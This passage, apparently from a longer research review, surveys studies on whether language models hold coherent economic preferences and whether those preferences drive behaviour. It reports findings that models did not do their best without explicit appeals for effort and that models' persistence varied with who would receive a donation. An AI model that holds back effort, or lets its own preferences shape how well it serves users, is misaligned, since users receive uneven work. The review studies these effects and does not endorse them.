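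Most of the models also strongly preferred a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, but this preference alone doesn't violate expected utility. Both bets won only if a red ball was drawn, so a model that assigned red a probability below one half in the unknown urn would make the same choice. The model's choices would violate expected utility, as in Ellsberg's paradox, only if it also preferred the known urn when black won.

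In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored each model on six properties.

| Property | Scores of the 12 models | What a score of 1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.758–1.000 | Answering only with one of the letters on offer |
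| Reflexivity | 0.000–0.836 | Choosing each letter equally often when the portfolios are identical |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk |
| Transitivity | 0.857–1.000 | Preferring a to c whenever it prefers a to b and b to c |
| Continuity | 1.000 | Switching preference somewhere between a worse portfolio and a better one |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.122–0.920 | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them |

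Several of these scores don't fully test the properties they are named after. A model with preferential gaps can score 1 for completeness by always writing a letter, and a model that switches abruptly can score 1 for continuity. The last property concerns adding an option to the list, so it is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Buchanan and Foster could not have tested that axiom with these questions, because a return and a standard deviation don't specify a lottery.

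The scores for transitivity are more informative. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.957, where random answers would score 0.5. Before calculating these scores, Buchanan and Foster removed each model's position bias, which was large. When the two portfolios were identical, so that neither choice was better, nine of the models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Another test measured how much adding a third option changed the odds between the original two. Five of the models scored below 0.5, the score that corresponds to a threefold change. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not.

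Strength of preference matters when a program uses a model's answers to make decisions for someone. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for dollar valuations of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and the flights cost $350 and $200. The second flight is the better deal by $50. If the researchers ask directly how much the second flight's price could rise before the person would be indifferent between the two, the answer should also be $50.

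The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over repeated answers. No single utility function in dollars could reproduce both sets of answers. The test assumes that an offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price, so the disagreement could be due to that assumption instead. It also measures a model's judgements about another person, not the model's own preferences. But it shows that a model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent amounts, which a test of transitivity would not detect.

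Andrews reports that in 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, the choices had few chances to conflict. A later study found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more.

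Echenique and Saito devised a test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain an agent's purchases. According to Andrews, no one appears to have run a test like this on language models yet. Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models state do not fully account for their decisions, which hints that models would fail such a test. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer a model's goals from its choices and stated probabilities. Such a method can infer the wrong goals if the choices depend on other probabilities.

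Some of Andrews's other examples concern whether competence removes incoherence. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built Dutch books and money pumps that work on language models, so the models' inconsistencies can be exploited in practice. But Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to forecast events more accurately also made its forecasts more consistent with one another, even though the training did not reward consistency. Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of effect, at least for beliefs. Andrews suggests going further by penalizing incoherence during training, though he notes that this would not by itself give a model good goals.

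### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's fitted utility for an outcome from its internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The model's activity therefore contains this information, but the model might not use it for anything besides answering questions about preferences.

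Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, using the same kind of forced choices and the same normal distributions. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved across countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by the usual standard these models had coherent preferences.

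The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was for.

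| Comparison | How often the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, either overall or for any single combination of model and task. The appeals for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could recognize it.

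Without those appeals, the null result would be weak evidence. An agent that can write well without effort should do its best for any outcome it likes, whether the outcome ranks high or low, so the two pieces of work would be equally good even if the agent cared a great deal. But the appeals improved the models' work, so the models were evidently not doing their best without them. In the discussion of a forum post on the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a co-author adds that offering a preferred outcome did not raise quality above the baseline, which the appeals easily beat.

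The result rules out a large average effect on these tasks, but the interval includes effects of two or three percentage points. Several explanations remain possible. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Nearly all the outcomes were things that someone might want to fund, and a preference for saving one group over another could decide a forced choice but be too weak to affect an essay. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so the consequences of winning can affect how a model writes. But developers train models not to assist with harm, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than a sign that the model weighs outcomes in general.

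A preference might also affect what a model chooses to do but not how well it does it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in an agentic task where the model's work led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that models' preferences are only a way of answering questionnaires, and it suggests that short writing tasks may be poorly suited to detecting such effects.

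*Social Priors* (2026) asks a model to choose between two tasks, such as a piece of creative writing and something tedious, and then complete the one it picks. The researchers run each pair in both orders and let the model opt out. This setup makes the choice less hypothetical than a question about asteroids or kayaks. But they infer the model's preference from the probabilities of the two answer letters at the start of its reply, before it has done any work, so the measurement alone cannot show whether the model would stick with the task it picked.
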